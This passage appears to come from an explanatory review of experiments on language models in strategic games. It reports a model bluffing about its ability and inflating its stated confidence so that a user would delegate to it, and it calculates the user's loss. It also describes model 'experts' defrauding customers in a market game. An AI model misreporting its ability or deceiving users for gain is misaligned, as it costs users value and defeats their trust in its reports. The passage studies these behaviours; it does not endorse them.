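| β | Robust, measured | Robust, equilibrium | Fragile, measured | Fragile, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
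| 19 | 55% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 64% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| 0.54 | 75% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

At β = 0.54, equilibrium predicts a bluffing rate of 1 at all 16 pairs of beliefs where the user trusts the agent, whereas the measured average was 0.716. The model bluffed more when it was impatient, but the increase was about as large in the robust region, where theory predicts no increase.

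In the fragile region at higher values of β, the model's bluffing rates closely match the equilibrium rates only on average. The equilibrium rates behind the 57 percent average range from 14 to 93 percent depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates stayed between 52 and 62 percent. When Arghal and colleagues compared pairs of belief states with the same kind of equilibrium, the model bluffed more in the state with the higher equilibrium rate in 8 of 16 pairs, the number expected by chance.

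The prompt also required the model to estimate its payoff from each report, in the current round and the next. When its estimates favoured one report, the model chose that report 95 percent of the time. But the estimates were too low. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, they implied, on average, only a 68 percent chance that she would. In the robust region, where the second fee was also certain, the model's estimate of that fee was 44 percent of the true amount. Using the model's estimates of future value instead of the true values in the theory's decision rule reproduces the unexpected increase in that region.

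So the model mostly chose well given its expectations, but it predicted the user's behaviour badly. Sequential rationality requires both good choices and good predictions. The share of the lost payoff due to each kind of error depends on the prompt. In a version with a direct question about what the user would do, 61 percent of the model's lost payoff came from not acting on its own answer. Across five prompts describing the same game, the bluffing rate ranged from 56 to 86 percent. The equilibrium is the same for all five, so it cannot explain this variation.

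### Real mathematics questions

In a second experiment, the same model estimated its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once as a strategic agent in the first round of the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
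| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Extra confidence when correct | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence is at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from a fall in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. In the game, 56 percent of the reports claimed complete certainty, and stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only half as well as before. This loss of information is clearer evidence of strategic reporting than the rise in overconfidence.

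### What the reports cost the user

Arghal and colleagues measured the harm from the bluffing in the first experiment by calculating how much a user would gain from an agent that always reported truthfully. A user who takes the agent's reports at face value loses 68 percent of that gain. Of this loss, 71 percent is due to lost information, because even a user who knows exactly how often the agent bluffs cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones when both arrive with the same report. She could recover only the other 29 percent.

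The 68 percent loss is calculated, not observed. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always report high in the second round, and about two thirds of the loss falls in that round. The prompt with the least informative reports gives a loss of 85 percent.

A more able agent does less harm. If every agent is strategic and fewer than 64 percent are able, a user who believes the reports does worse than she would with no agent. Even if all are able, she loses 36 percent of the possible gain. Knowing how strategic agents report can also hurt her if she is wrong about the kind of agent she faces. If more than 73 percent of strategic agents are able, a user who knows the reporting rule but underestimates their ability does worse than one who believes every report.

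### Other tests from 2026

Language models struggle to play mixed strategies even in simple games. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested several models on matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Without a randomising tool, their choices differed significantly from equilibrium in all 36 comparisons. In one role, equilibrium requires an even split in both versions of the game, but Gemma 4 31B chose the same action 56 percent of the time in one version and 97 percent in the other. The precise mixing predicted for fragile reputations is therefore unlikely to describe such models well.

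Some language models' play in repeated games resembles reputation building. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten-round games such as the prisoners' dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Affonso compares this with the theory that a small chance of meeting a cooperative partner sustains cooperation until near the end. However, a player with no beliefs about types would produce the same pattern if it returned cooperation and defected on seeing the words "round 10 of 10". Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, which a purely selfish player would not do, so partners of models like this have reason to think they may be facing a cooperative type.

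Such comparisons make sense only if the prompts specify how long the game lasts. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier analysis, which counted cooperation in a 15-round prisoners' dilemma as a failure of backward induction. The prompts did not mention a final round, and cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know which round is last.

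Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, did tell their agents the number of rounds. GPT-5.1 played 16 rounds as customers and as experts, who could sell the customers inadequate treatments. The same backward induction as in the chain-store game implies that letting customers recognise an expert who has cheated them should make no difference. When the prompt told experts to maximise their own payoff, recognition reduced the customers' combined income from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. When experts had no stated objective, recognition raised that income from $103 to $184. Customers bought when prices were low and did little to punish fraud, so experts had little reason to protect a reputation.

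None of these experiments isolates belief consistency, because a player with wrong expectations may have misread the evidence or mispredicted the other player's strategy. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses prompts that could separate these two errors. The prompts describe two possible types of opponent and give each type's exact probability of choosing each action. The model therefore does not have to work out the opponent's strategy, and Bayes' rule gives one correct belief after any history.
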